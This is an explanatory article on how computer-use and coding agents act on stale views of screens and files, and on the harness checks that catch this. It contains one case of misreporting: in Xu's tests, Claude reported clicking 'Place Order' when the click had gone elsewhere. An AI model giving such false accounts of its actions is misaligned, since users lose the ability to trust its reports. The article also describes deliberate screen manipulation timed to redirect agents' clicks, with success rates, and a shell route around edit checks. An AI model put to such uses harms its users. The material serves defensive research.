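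Li and Shi compared the usual loop, with one screenshot per step and no sound, with a software layer they call AOI. AOI captures extra frames between steps, transcribes speech, and gives the model a list of the elements on the page. It also has the model write down what it sees so that the information is still available after the images are gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38 tasks with the usual loop and 82 with AOI. GPT-5.4 went from 37 to 57, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 21 to 69.

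| Tasks | Screenshots only | With AOI |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts, meetings, phone calls, interviews | 10 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Screencasts, carousels, dashboards, brief notifications | 20 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Documents that others are editing | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Games | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

More than half of the 44-task gain is in the first row, where the answer is usually spoken and an agent without sound has little chance. A low score there has nothing to do with stale observations. (Su and colleagues left out the tasks that need audio, and on the remaining 49 NightWatch raised an agent's success from 39.5% to 44.2%.)

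Better perception also explains only part of the gain. Claude completed 57 tasks when Li and Shi supplied only the element list and the new prompt format, without extra frames or sound. The list may have helped partly by letting the model act on elements instead of coordinates. The new format also helped on 50 pages that never change, where AOI raised the score from 43 to 50. Much of the effect must therefore come from something other than timing.

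AOI lowered the scores of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the games, which are the tasks most relevant to stale actions. Li and Shi attribute this to longer observation time, which rose from 2.5 to 12 seconds per task for Claude. Observing for longer gives an agent a more complete picture, but the game changes in the meantime. The size of the loss is uncertain because they ran each configuration once and each family has only ten tasks. Two repeats of Claude's run with AOI gave 78 and 76 instead of 82.

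The other benchmark stays closer to desktop work. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built DynamicGUIBench on top of OSWorld, with 149 tasks in ten application domains. They sort its hidden changes into four kinds:

- A warning or login failure interrupts the work.
- The task refers to something recent, such as the last setting used, that is no longer on the screen.
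- A list such as an inbox or a set of search results changes its order or contents.
- A brief piece of text, video or subtitle tells the agent what to do.

In one example, a cache-error message with an instruction to click "Refresh" appears and then disappears before the next screenshot. An ordinary agent never sees it and clicks "Login" over and over. The changing lists are more like DynWeb's layout cases, because the third message in an inbox may be a different message a few seconds later.

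The best existing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7%. Liu and colleagues' agent, which receives selected frames from a recording of the screen, completed 22.1%, but it relies on a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to review its progress. When Qwen3-VL-8B was also the reviewer, the agent completed only 11.3%, less than Qwen3-VL-8B did alone. Adding only the selected frames raised the score from 15.1% to 17.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the stronger reviewer.

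Qwen3-VL-8B completed only 25.8% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, where little changes by itself, so it would probably have failed many of these tasks on a still screen too. Without a paused version of each task for comparison, like the one Chen and Wang used, we can't tell from these low scores how many failures the changing screen caused.

### Can a model tell what changed?

Even if a harness detects the change and gives the model a new screenshot, the model still has to work out what is different and whether it matters. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested how well models identify what had changed, using recordings of people doing office work in about 15 Linux applications. It covered eight models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

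In one test, models see 1,550 pairs of screenshots, taken just before and just after an action, and have to name the action. They recognised clicks well, with a best F1 score of 0.96 (F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect). They did worse on drags, at about 0.75, and on keyboard commands, at 0.66. The best model gave the exact keys for fewer than half of the keyboard commands. Some of these actions barely change the screen; saving a file, for instance, may change a single character in the title bar.

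In the other test, the model puts three shuffled screenshots from one recording in order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to reject it without being told it might be there. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, getting about 65% of the sets entirely right, both with and without an intruder. Random guessing would get about 8%.

At its best, Claude Opus 4.8 found the intruder in 97.1% of the sets but got the whole answer right in only 51.4%. When it found the intruder, it put the remaining two screenshots in the right order about 53% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Evidently it could recognize a screen that did not belong to the task, but it could not tell which of two screens came later.

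This matters for an agent whose context holds several screenshots of the same page. If it can't tell a $500 page from a later $700 page by their contents, it has to rely on the harness to label them. The test is harder than that situation because harnesses normally present screenshots in order, but it is also easier because the models had no deadline and could retry each item up to three times, with Pillai and colleagues keeping the best result. The screenshots in a set may be minutes apart, and no model had to decide whether a pending action was still right. The results therefore show a weakness that could lead to stale actions, but the test didn't measure how often such actions occur.

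### Changes made on purpose

A website or program can also change the screen deliberately while an agent is thinking, so that the agent's action has an effect its user never wanted. An accidental change is unlikely in any one gap between reading and acting, but that offers little protection here because the attacker chooses when the change happens. Jiang and colleagues designed DynWeb with such attacks in mind. They assume that the attacker controls only a site the agent visits, and that the page still works normally for a human visitor. They scored whether the agent took the wrong action, not how much damage would follow.

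Xu studied desktop agents and assumed a stronger attacker, one who can already run a program in the user's session. With no defence in place, three kinds of manipulation redirected the agents' actions at these rates:

| Manipulation | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind, most effective variant | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Second kind | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Third kind | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

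Each percentage comes from 45 trials on three simple tasks. The first row overstates how well the manipulation works on Claude, because two other variants of it never redirected Claude, and the rate across all three was 22.2%. The zero in the second row makes Qwen3.6-plus look more resistant than it is. Xu attributes that result to small differences in where the models click, rather than to Qwen3.6-plus noticing the change.

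An attacker who can run programs on someone's computer has many other ways to do harm, so Xu's rates are weak evidence of how much extra risk an agent brings. Jiang and colleagues' weaker attacker is more worrying, because agents often visit unfamiliar websites. In Xu's second and third manipulations, Claude reported that it had clicked "Place Order", as the user wanted, when its click had gone elsewhere, so a user who relied on the report would have had no reason to check.

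## How can a computer-use agent check the screen before it acts?

Programs that test websites had to cope with changing pages long before agents did. A test that clicks a button while the page is still loading may fail even though the site works, so browser-automation tools check an element before they act on it. Many web agents run on these tools, so they get the same checks. More elaborate methods record every change to the page, compare screenshots, or add a second model that watches the screen.

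### References that fail when the page changes

A browser stores a page as a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model). Under W3C's *WebDriver* (2018), the standard for controlling a browser from another program, a program that finds an element, such as a "Buy" button, receives a reference to it. If the page later removes the button from the DOM, any command that uses the reference fails with a "stale element reference" error, and the program has to find the button again. Selenium's *Class StaleElementReferenceException* documents the same error in Selenium, the testing tool from which WebDriver grew. WebDriver also returns an error when something else, such as a pop-up covering the button, would intercept a click.

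This protects against clicking the wrong element, but the agent can still click the right one without noticing that the price has changed. The check can also raise false alarms, because many sites update part of a page by replacing its elements with identical new ones, which breaks the old references even though nothing has changed for the user.

Playwright, a newer automation tool, runs a series of checks before each click. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, the click goes ahead only when all of these hold:

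- The description of the target matches exactly one element.
- The element is visible.
- It has kept the same position and size for at least two animation frames.
- No other element would receive a click at that point.
- The element is enabled.

If a check fails, Playwright retries until a time limit, then reports an error. Developers can also register a handler to close a known kind of pop-up, such as a subscription prompt, so that it need not stop the task. Playwright looks for the pop-up before each action that requires checks and, if it is there, runs the handler first.

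These checks make sure that the click reaches its target, but the target may no longer be the element the agent saw. Playwright uses the description to find the element again on every try. In an example from its documentation, a form disables its "Sign Up" button while the server checks a user name, then replaces it with a new, enabled button, which Playwright waits for and clicks. A tester wants this, but an agent's click on "Buy" would also go through if the page had redrawn the button and raised the price.

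The version of Playwright made for agents ties element references more closely to what the model saw. It gives the model a text outline of the page, called a snapshot, that assigns each element a short label such as e5. Playwright's *Snapshots* describes the labels as valid until the page changes. If the model uses a label that is missing from the current snapshot, the tool rejects it and suggests taking a new snapshot. The model can pass a description instead, but Playwright recommends labels because they point to the exact element the model just saw. Most of the tools also return a new snapshot after every action, so the model starts each decision with a recent view of the page, though the page can still change while the model is deciding.

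A staleness check can also fail when the page hasn't changed. *Browser_click always returns "Element reference is stale"*, a bug report on the forum for the code editor Cursor, describes a built-in browser tool that rejected every click as stale, even immediately after a snapshot of an unchanging page with one button. Typing with the same references worked. One report is not enough to tell how common such faults are, but an agent that gets this error can't easily tell that the page never changed.

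Desktop programs provide descriptions of their buttons and fields for screen readers, and these are similar to element references. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, use these descriptions to let an agent press a button directly instead of clicking a point on the screen, and their software can reject a target as stale. They warn that the descriptions can be incomplete or out of date. Adding TACTILE raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent on a set of Mac tasks from 41.1% to 50.0%, but this reflects the whole tool, and much of the gain may be unrelated to stale actions.

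An agent that sends several actions at once also risks having the first action invalidate the rest. In its 0.x versions, Browser Use let the model send up to four actions per step by default, for example to fill in four fields of a form. The harness ran them in order until the page changed, then correctly skipped the rest, which the model had chosen for the old page. This rule does not help when the price changes before the first action runs. In version 1.0, the model instead writes a block of Python code for each step, and Browser Use runs the whole block before the next model call. Stopping partway now depends on that code and the functions it calls.

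### Recording every change while the model thinks

Jiang and colleagues watch the whole page instead of one element. Their method, which they call pre-execution validation, works like this:

1. When the agent observes the page, the harness switches on two recorders built into the browser. One, MutationObserver, records elements that appear or disappear, text that changes, and changes to attributes such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. The other, ResizeObserver, records visible elements that change size.
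2. Both recorders run while the model thinks.
3. Just before the action, the harness reads the two records. If both are empty, it performs the action. If either contains anything, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues added this check to OpenAI's sample app, which had failed all 14 DynWeb cases. When they ran each case ten times with the check, the app never took the wrong action. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model's reasoning took 5 to 15 seconds.

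The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because every DynWeb case contains a change and a harness that cancelled every action would have scored just as well. In practice, it also matters how often the check cancels an action that was still right. Jiang and colleagues give no figure for this, but they acknowledge that refreshing advertisements and other harmless updates can cause needless pauses. On a page where share prices update every few seconds, an agent that thinks for ten seconds would find a change almost every time and might never get to act.

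The recorders also miss some changes. They cover frames embedded in the page only if those frames come from the same site, which leaves out many advertisements and payment forms. They cannot detect that a login code has expired on the server if the page doesn't change. Xu points out that a monitor inside the browser cannot detect a notification or window that the operating system puts over the browser.

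A short gap remains between reading the records and performing the action. Jiang and colleagues measured it at about 0.13 seconds, roughly one seventy-seventh of a ten-second planning time. To see whether an attacker could hit it, they started with a simple model. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. An attacker who controls the page can schedule a change but cannot see when planning ends. If w is shorter than b − a, the best chance of landing the change in the gap is

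w / (b − a)

With planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the predicted success rate is the 0.13-second usable gap divided by the 5-second range, or 2.6%. In a real browser, the attack succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts when the change always came at 13 seconds, and three times in 1,000 when it came at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds. The model predicts about 26 successes in each case, so the planning times were probably more spread out than assumed, or the usable gap was shorter than 0.13 seconds.

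If accidental changes occur at the invented rate used earlier, one a minute, shortening the gap from 6.51 seconds to 0.13 seconds cuts the chance of a change during the gap from about 10% to 0.2%.

### Comparing screenshots just before the click

Agents that work on the whole desktop can't rely on the DOM, because most of what they see isn't a web page. Xu's method, called PUSV (pre-execution UI state verification), takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model reasoned about. It cancels the click if any of three checks fails:

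| What PUSV compares | When it cancels the click |
|---|---|
| A square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click | Structural similarity falls below 0.92 |
| The rest of the screen | More than 0.2% of pixels differ noticeably in brightness |
| The list of open windows | A new window has a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title |

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the patterns in two images, and identical images score 1. In Xu's tests without an attacker, the square around the click always scored at least 0.97. When a manipulation covered the target, the score was usually between 0.5 and 0.65, but the highest was 0.89, so the threshold has a smaller margin for error than the typical scores suggest.

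With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, PUSV stopped all 180 manipulated clicks. In 135 of these trials something new appeared on the screen, and in 45 a hidden window came to the front over the button. Comparing images of the square around the click caught 75, and comparing the rest of the screen caught the other 105. Checking the window list caught none that the image comparisons had missed. Xu needed both comparisons because a notice in the corner leaves the target unchanged, while a small window over the button changes almost nothing else.

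PUSV did much worse when the manipulation left no visible trace. In another 45 trials, an invisible layer over the web page captured the click. PUSV stopped only one of these clicks, because an unrelated animation had changed 0.4% of the screen. The two screenshots otherwise looked the same, so no comparison of images could have helped. A check for which element would receive the click, like Playwright's, should detect such a layer, but it would not detect a change to where the page's real button sends the order.

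Xu reports no false positives in 30 trials without an attacker, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The animation that stopped one click was effectively a false alarm too, since Xu accepts that it would have happened without an attack. All the tests ran on a clean Ubuntu desktop where little moves. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, and a standard advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels is 18 times that size.

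Su and colleagues later ran PUSV on busier pages as a baseline for NightWatch. On 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, an agent using PUSV completed 33.3%, compared with 39.5% for an agent with no check. Most of the loss came from live dashboards, where success fell from 70.4% to 51.9%, and from brief notifications, where it fell from 36.7% to 20.0%. Su and colleagues explain that PUSV cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. Each cancelled click requires another call to the model, during which the dashboard may refresh again.

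PUSV was also slower when Su and colleagues tested it. They found that taking the screenshot and listing the windows added 1.4 seconds to each checked click, whereas Xu measured less than 0.1 seconds per check.

### A small model that watches the screen

NightWatch tries to judge what a change on the screen means. A model with 0.8 billion parameters, which Su and colleagues call the watcher, monitors the screen while the agent's much larger model reasons and acts. The watcher outputs a probability for each answer to a set of fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the element under the planned click is still there, but it never chooses an action. Ordinary code then compares these probabilities with fixed thresholds.

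To save computing time, a simpler program first compares successive images of the screen, ten times a second, and calls the watcher only when enough pixels have changed. There are three rules:

| Rule | When it applies | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | While the agent reasons | The probability of a new dialog, an error message or a different page is at least 0.5 | Cancel the reasoning and start again from the current screen |
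| Void | Just before the action | The probability that the target has gone, changed or become covered, or that a new dialog has appeared, is at least 0.8 | Discard the action and start again |
| Wake | After the action | The screen has been still for 0.3 s, the probability that it has settled is at least 0.99, and the probability that it is loading is below 0.5 | Take the next screenshot now |

A single probability above the threshold triggers either of the first two rules. Su and colleagues allow at most two interrupts and two voids per step, so a constantly changing page cannot block the agent forever. The wake rule has fallbacks for when the watcher's output is uncertain, and the agent never waits more than ten seconds.

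A game of whack-a-mole illustrates the void rule. The agent saw a mole in the centre hole and took almost five seconds to prepare a click there. By then the mole had moved, so NightWatch discarded the click and took a new screenshot. The agent then hit the mole in its new hole. NightWatch won this game in all three runs, and the ordinary agent lost all three.

The interrupt rule can act much earlier than a check before the click. In another task, the agent had to report the third in a series of error codes, but its screenshot showed only two. The third appeared while the agent was reasoning. NightWatch cancelled the reasoning at once, and the next screenshot showed the code. PUSV would have let the agent finish reasoning about the old screenshot. Because it interrupts earlier, NightWatch discarded only 2.5 seconds of model output per task on OSWorld, compared with 15 for PUSV.

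The wake rule prevents a different problem, taking a screenshot while the screen is still changing. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs, half of the actions took effect within about 1.2 seconds, but one in a hundred took nearly 16 seconds or longer, so no fixed pause suits both. Waiting until nothing moves isn't enough either, because a page often stands still while it loads. Su and colleagues therefore trained the watcher on recorded screens, labelling a still screen as settled if it stayed the same for another second. In a later check, the watcher correctly ended the wait on 183 of 196 final screens and ended it too early at 1 of 201 other moments.

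### What NightWatch improved

Su and colleagues tested NightWatch on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, the checked version of OSWorld, and on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that need no sound. They ran every task three times with each of two models. The baselines were PUSV, an ordinary agent with fixed pauses, and Li and Shi's AOI, which captures extra frames between steps. They switched off AOI's list of page elements so that every method worked from screenshots.

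| Model and method | OSWorld success | Steps classed as stale | Time outside model calls, per OSWorld task | DynaCU-Bench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, ordinary | 66.3% | 17.4% | 197 s | 39.5% |
| with AOI | 63.0% | 8.9% | 266 s | 37.4% |
| with PUSV | 67.3% | 12.2% | 219 s | 33.3% |
| with NightWatch | 68.0% | 8.3% | 133 s | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | 56.3% | 17.2% | 190 s | 34.7% |
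| with AOI | 56.3% | 12.7% | 125 s | 34.0% |
| with PUSV | 58.7% | 13.2% | 166 s | 32.0% |
| with NightWatch | 58.7% | 11.8% | 112 s | 34.7% |

NightWatch's clearest benefit is saving time. It cut the time spent outside model calls by 33% with one model and 41% with the other, both statistically significant reductions. Total time fell by only 8% and 11%, because the agent spends most of a task waiting for the model.

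The differences in OSWorld success are too small to mean much, and NightWatch had few stale actions to prevent there. It voided only three actions per hundred tasks and interrupted the agent about once every two tasks. Su and colleagues class a step as stale if almost anything on the screen changed between the screenshot and the action. When they counted only changes around the target, the ordinary MiMo agent's rate was 1.2% of targeted actions instead of 17.4%, and NightWatch lowered it to 0.8%. The narrower count misses important changes elsewhere on the screen, such as a new price, but it suggests that few clicks on an ordinary desktop would hit something different from what the agent saw.

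On DynaCU-Bench, the rise from 39.5% to 44.2% is about two more tasks out of 49. Results varied between runs by about that much, and there was no rise with Qwen3.8-27B. Su and colleagues also rebuilt the ordinary agent's fixed pause inside NightWatch's control program. That version completed 33.3% of the tasks, so the two versions of the fixed pause differed by more than NightWatch's apparent gain.

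Removing parts of NightWatch gives somewhat better evidence that the parts work. Without the void rule, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%, and success fell from 44.2% to 36.1%. Success fell to 38.1% without the wake rule and to 30.6% without interrupts. A version that made all its decisions from pixel differences also reached only 30.6%. A version whose watcher had 27 billion parameters reached only 32.7%, probably because the watcher took 7.6 seconds to answer. The success comparisons all use the same 44.2%, so if the three runs behind it were unusually good, every comparison overstates the benefit.

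NightWatch cannot help when the screen changes faster than the agent can respond. The ordinary MiMo agent and the one with NightWatch both failed 21 of the 49 tasks in every run. On those tasks the model needed about nine seconds per step, and many of the notifications and games had changed by then. Cancelling an action gives the agent a newer screenshot, but the model needs just as long to choose the next action. Correcting the pending action to fit the new screen can be faster than starting again.

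### Prices, advertisements and clocks

These methods differ most in which changes they let pass. The table shows how each method would treat three changes on the ticket page, based on how the method works rather than on a test.

| Method | The price changes, away from the button | An advertisement changes, away from the button | A clock on the page ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element references | Buys anyway | Continues | Continues |
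| Recording page changes | Cancels | Cancels, unless the change is inside a frame from another site | Cancels |
| PUSV | Probably buys anyway, because a few digits cover too few pixels | Usually cancels | Usually continues |
| NightWatch | Probably buys anyway | Usually continues, unless the advertisement looks like a dialog | Continues |

NightWatch filters out changes to clocks and advertisements. The program that compares images skips very small changes and, on OSWorld, the clock in the top bar. The watcher sorts each larger change into one of eight types, and NightWatch doesn't interrupt the agent if the watcher classifies the change as trivial or unrelated to the task with at least 60% confidence.

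But a new price would probably also go undetected. It isn't a dialog, an error or a different page, and the void rule mainly covers the area around the "Buy" button. The watcher receives up to 240 characters of the user's instruction, which could include the $600 limit, but none of its 16 questions covers whether the user's conditions still hold. Su and colleagues kept the questions general so that they would work in any application.

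Only the page recorder would reliably stop the $700 purchase, but it would also stop a $500 purchase on the same page because a clock had changed. This would hardly matter on a static page, but if the page changes often, a user who gets an alert at every step will probably learn to dismiss the alerts.

How often harmless changes trigger these methods depends on the pages, and there is little evidence about it. On OSWorld, PUSV cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps. NightWatch voided about three actions per 100 tasks there and about 76 per 100 tasks on DynaCU-Bench, where the pages change far more. Su and colleagues do not report what share of these were mistakes.

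### Why checking and clicking remain two steps

All these checks leave some time before the click in which the page can change. W3C defines each WebDriver command as a separate request with its own response, so a program that reads the price and then clicks "Buy" sends two commands. The page's scripts, timers and network connections keep running between the two.

The check may also miss a change that has already happened. Jiang and colleagues explain that browsers deliver records of page changes through a queue, so the harness may find no record of a recent change. A screenshot is out of date by the time a program has compared it with another. NightWatch's check before an action takes about 0.25 seconds, nearly twice the gap left by the page recorder. Xu estimates that asking a large model to look again would add about five seconds, which creates a new gap almost as long as the original one.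 Checks that extract more meaning from the screen tend to take longer, and the screen can change while they run.

A script inside the page can check more reliably, because browsers run one piece of a page's code to the end before starting the next. The script can read the displayed price and press the button without any other script on that page changing the price in between. However, some sites ignore clicks that come from scripts, and the agent has to know in advance which number to compare with which limit. The method also doesn't work for desktop programs.

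Jiang and colleagues propose two additions to browsers. One would let an agent briefly freeze part of a page, such as the area around a button, while it checks and clicks. The other would let the agent attach a condition to a click, for example that the button is still the same element in the same place. The browser would test the condition and click in a single step, or report that the condition had failed. This resembles HTTP's If-Match header, except that the browser checks the condition instead of the server.

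Even a frozen page shows only the last price the seller's server sent, and the fare may have risen since then. The agent could be sure of paying no more than $600 only if the seller accepted orders that include that limit.

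## How do coding tools stop an agent from editing a file that has changed?

Text editors faced this problem before coding agents did, because a file open in one program can change on disk while someone is typing. The operating system updates a file's modification time when a program writes to it. According to GNU's *Buffer Modification Time*, the Emacs editor records this timestamp and later compares it with the file's current one. If the two differ, another program has probably written to the file.

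Many coding agent harnesses have a read-before-edit rule. The harness records a file's timestamp or version when the agent reads it, and rejects an edit if the file has changed since. This is a version guard like HTTP's If-Match header, except that the harness enforces it instead of a server.

Some projects only put the rule in the prompt. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, instructs coding agents to read the whole file immediately before editing it. This shortens the check-use gap if the model complies, but nothing blocks the edit if the model skips the read.

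### What the harness records

Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent. Feldman, in *Fix stale edits*, a change to Zed's source code from late 2025, made it store a file's modification time whenever the agent reads the file. Before an edit, Zed runs two checks:

1. If the file has unsaved changes in the editor, Zed refuses the edit and tells the agent to ask the user to save them.
2. If the modification time differs from the stored one, Zed refuses the edit and tells the agent to read the file again.

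After a successful edit, Zed stores the file's new modification time so that the agent's own change doesn't block its next edit. Zed treats any difference between the stored and current times as a change, even if someone only reset the computer's clock.

Feldman's code misses some cases. If Zed has no stored time for a file, the edit goes ahead. The record also starts empty when a user reopens a saved conversation, although the model's context may still contain text it read from the file earlier. Reading ten lines stores a time for the whole file, so the agent may never have seen the part it is about to change. The check also runs before the model writes the replacement text, so the file can change again in the few seconds that takes.

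Claude Code used to be stricter. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, versions before 2.1.208, which came out in mid-2026, refused any edit to a file that Claude had not read in the conversation or that had changed on disk since Claude read it. Finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a blog post about the older behaviour, describes two checks. The first ran before Claude Code asked the user to approve the edit, so that users didn't review edits that were bound to fail. The second ran after approval, because the user might have taken minutes to respond.

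The older version of Claude Code did not switch to any other task between the second check and the write. This blocked only the harness's own tasks. A formatter or another agent runs as a separate program and could still write to the file in the tiny gap between the two steps, so they were not atomic, although Finisky treats them as such.

Anthropic now lets Claude edit a file that has changed since Claude read it, if the text to be replaced still appears there exactly and unambiguously. The tool's result then includes a note that the file has other changes, so that Claude can reread it before making edits that depend on the surrounding code. If the text doesn't match, Claude has to read the file before editing it. Newer models can also edit a file they have never read, as long as reading it would not require the user's permission. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must always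 read the file first.

The definition of reading is also fairly loose. Viewing a file with a shell command such as `grep` satisfies the rule if the command prints any of the file's text, so a single matching line can be enough. An agent can therefore satisfy the rule without having seen the part of the file its edit relies on.

### Edits that carry their own condition

Claude Code can relax its rule because its Edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another. Suppose the agent wants to raise a limit:

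```
old text:   MAX_FILES = 10
new text:   MAX_FILES = 20
```

If a colleague has already changed the 10 to a 5, the edit fails because the old text is no longer there. This works much like compare-and-swap, applied to a few lines of text instead of a number. Changes elsewhere in the file don't block the edit, although they would cause a modification-time check to fail.

Other kinds of edit have a weaker condition or none. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, which developers can build into their own agents, has one command that replaces text and another that inserts text at a line number. Zed's *Tools* lists a tool that replaces specific text and another that overwrites a whole file. Codex uses patches, which quote some of the lines around each change to show where it belongs. The table shows what happens with each kind of edit if the harness does not separately check whether the file has changed.

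| Form of edit | A colleague has added ten lines above the target | A colleague has changed the target line |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an exact string | Lands in the right place | Fails |
| Apply a patch with context lines | Usually lands in the right place | Usually fails, but loose matching may let it through |
| Insert at a line number | Lands ten lines too early | Goes ahead |
| Overwrite the whole file | Erases the ten lines | Erases the colleague's change |

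Harness Architecture's *File Editing and Patches*, a comparison of several coding agents, notes that Codex rejects a whole patch if it cannot parse it, even when the patch covers several files. This prevents a malformed patch from being partly applied. A well-formed patch can still be out of date, and the only way to detect this is to compare the lines it quotes with the current file.

Overwriting a file is the riskiest of these because the agent doesn't quote any existing text for the harness to compare with the file. Yet Anthropic lets newer models overwrite a file they haven't read in the session, under the same conditions as an edit. (Jupyter notebooks and files that Claude has read only in part still require a full read.) An agent that rewrites a file from what it remembers of an earlier session could erase a colleague's work without triggering an error.

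An edit can also land in the wrong place even when the text matches exactly. Suppose an agent is about to change `return total` in a function that computes prices, but a colleague first deletes that function and adds one that computes weights and ends with the same line. The text still appears exactly once, so the edit succeeds in the wrong function. A longer quotation would have prevented this, but since April 2026 Claude Code has used shorter ones to save output, according to Anthropic's changelog. Shorter quotations were less risky when Claude Code still refused to edit files that had changed. Similarly, an instruction to replace every occurrence of some text will replace any that a colleague has just added.

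Some tools accept inexact matches because models often get small details of the old text wrong. Finisky found that older versions of Claude Code ignored the difference between curly and straight quotation marks, which seems harmless. The tool in Open Agent Tools Coder's *Source code for oats.tool.edit* is much more lenient. If it can't find the exact text, it looks for a block that is more than 80% similar, and as a last resort it rebuilds the whole file with the intended change.

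In the example above, `MAX_FILES = 10` has 14 characters, `MAX_FILES = 5` has 13, and the first 12 are the same. The usual similarity score in Python's text-comparison library is twice the number of shared characters divided by the total length, which here is 24/27, or about 89%. A search with an 80% threshold could therefore match the colleague's line and replace the 5 with 20, even though the colleague's change should have stopped the edit.

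### Telling the model that a file has changed

A coding tool can notify the model that a file has changed before the model writes an edit, whereas a refusal comes only afterward. In *assistant edit tool*, an earlier change to Zed, Zubiaga made the editor track which version of each file the model had read. Each new request to the model then included a list of files that had changed since. The list gave only the files' names, so the model had to open a file to see what had changed.

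A notification tool in Zed lists the files the user has modified since the agent last accessed them and includes a note that no immediate action is required. This avoids interrupting the agent for minor changes, such as a corrected comment, but it leaves the model to decide which changes matter.

Claude Code can also show the model a diff, a record of the changed lines. Diffs take up space in the context, so Claude Code limits their total size. AI Productivity's *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You* explains that Claude Code left out a file's diff when other modified files had used up that space, so the agent could keep working from the old text without knowing the file had changed. Version 2.1.124 added a short notice that such a file has changed and should be read again if the model needs its current contents.

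The allowance is most likely to run out when many files change at once, for example when a user switches branches or runs a formatter on the whole repository. Much of what the agent has read also becomes stale at these times. File names take little space, so a harness that has to drop the diffs can still list the changed files.

When a model reread an unchanged file, Claude Code used to return a short note that the file had not changed instead of the contents. This saved space, but the model had to rely on the copy further back in its context. Anthropic (2026) removed the note in November, and a repeated read now returns the contents.

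A notice sent with a request can't include changes that happen while the model is generating its answer. For longer waits, Claude Code has a Monitor tool that can watch a directory and report changes as they happen. But Claude has to start each watch, which lasts five minutes by default and thirty at most.

### When the change is in another file

An edit can be wrong even when every check on the edited file passes. Suppose a program uploads files to a service, and the maximum number of files per upload is stored in a separate file, limits.py. A user asks the agent to make the program respect that maximum.

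```
10:00   agent reads limits.py          MAX_FILES = 10
10:00   agent reads upload.py          send(files)
10:01   colleague changes limits.py    MAX_FILES = 5
10:02   agent edits upload.py          send(files[:10])
```

The last line sends at most the first ten files. The agent has read upload.py, nobody has changed it since, it has no unsaved changes, and `send(files)` appears exactly once, so the edit goes through. The program then tries to send ten files to a service that accepts five. No check covers limits.py, because the agent isn't writing to it. Write skew in databases has the same cause.

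A change notice might prevent this mistake. If the harness adds limits.py to its list of changed files before the model writes the edit, the model can read the file again and find the 5. The notice comes too late if the colleague saves the change while the model is writing. If the notice contains only the file's name, the model has to recognize that the 10 in its planned edit may be out of date.

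Claude Code can also report type errors after each edit if the user has installed a plugin for the programming language. If the colleague had renamed a function that the agent's new code calls, a type error would probably reveal the change. Type checking wouldn't help here, because 10 and 5 are both valid whole numbers.

The agent could avoid the problem by importing the limit from limits.py and writing `send(files[:MAX_FILES])`. The program would then look up the limit each time it runs, so it wouldn't matter if the agent had read an old value. This only works when the code can refer to the thing that changed. If the colleague had changed a function to return milliseconds instead of seconds, code written for seconds would call the right function but treat the result as seconds.

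Before each edit, the tool could check whether anything the agent has read has since changed. This would catch the colleague's change, but it would also often block edits that were still correct.

### Shell commands, formatters and repeated attempts

An agent that can run shell commands doesn't need the edit tool to change a file. This command tries to raise the same limit:

```
sed -i 's/MAX_FILES = 10/MAX_FILES = 20/' limits.py
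```

If the limit is now 5, `sed` finds nothing to replace but still reports success, whereas the edit tool would have returned an error. Other commands can replace a whole file without checking its contents.

Sometimes the harness's own error messages direct the agent to use the shell. Claude Code's edit tool does not edit files in certain older text encodings, because it might damage them. The error message suggests either using a shell command that preserves the encoding or asking the user about converting the file. Using the shell command also bypasses the checks for changes to the file.

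Formatters can cause the opposite problem: the harness blocks an edit that would have been fine. Young set up Claude Code for part of the code of Supabase, a database platform, so that two tools tidy a file after every edit. Under a strict rule against editing changed files, the agent's first edit succeeds, the formatter rewrites the file, and the harness refuses the second edit. Claude Code had this fault until version 2.1.90, released in April 2026. The version before it had added a warning for when Claude runs a formatter from the shell that changes files Claude has already read.

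Some of these refusals are justified. If the formatter has split a long line in two and the agent's next edit quotes the original line, the agent's copy is stale and it needs to read the file again. The refusal is unnecessary when the formatter changed only lines the agent isn't using.

A file's modification time can also change when its text doesn't. Finisky mentions cloud-sync services and antivirus programs as causes. The older Claude Code handled this by also comparing the contents, if Claude had read the whole file. A harness can also create false alarms by comparing a file's modification time with the computer's clock. A network drive's clock may differ from the computer's by a second or so, which can make the agent's own write look like a later change by someone else. Comparing two modification times of the same file, as Zed and Emacs do, avoids this.

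After a tool refuses an edit, the agent is supposed to read the file again and revise the edit. Some agents instead resend the same edit, which fails again for the same reason. These loops can run to hundreds of attempts. The check still protects the file, but the agent wastes time and model output. A harness can break the loop by limiting attempts or by returning the file's current text with the error.

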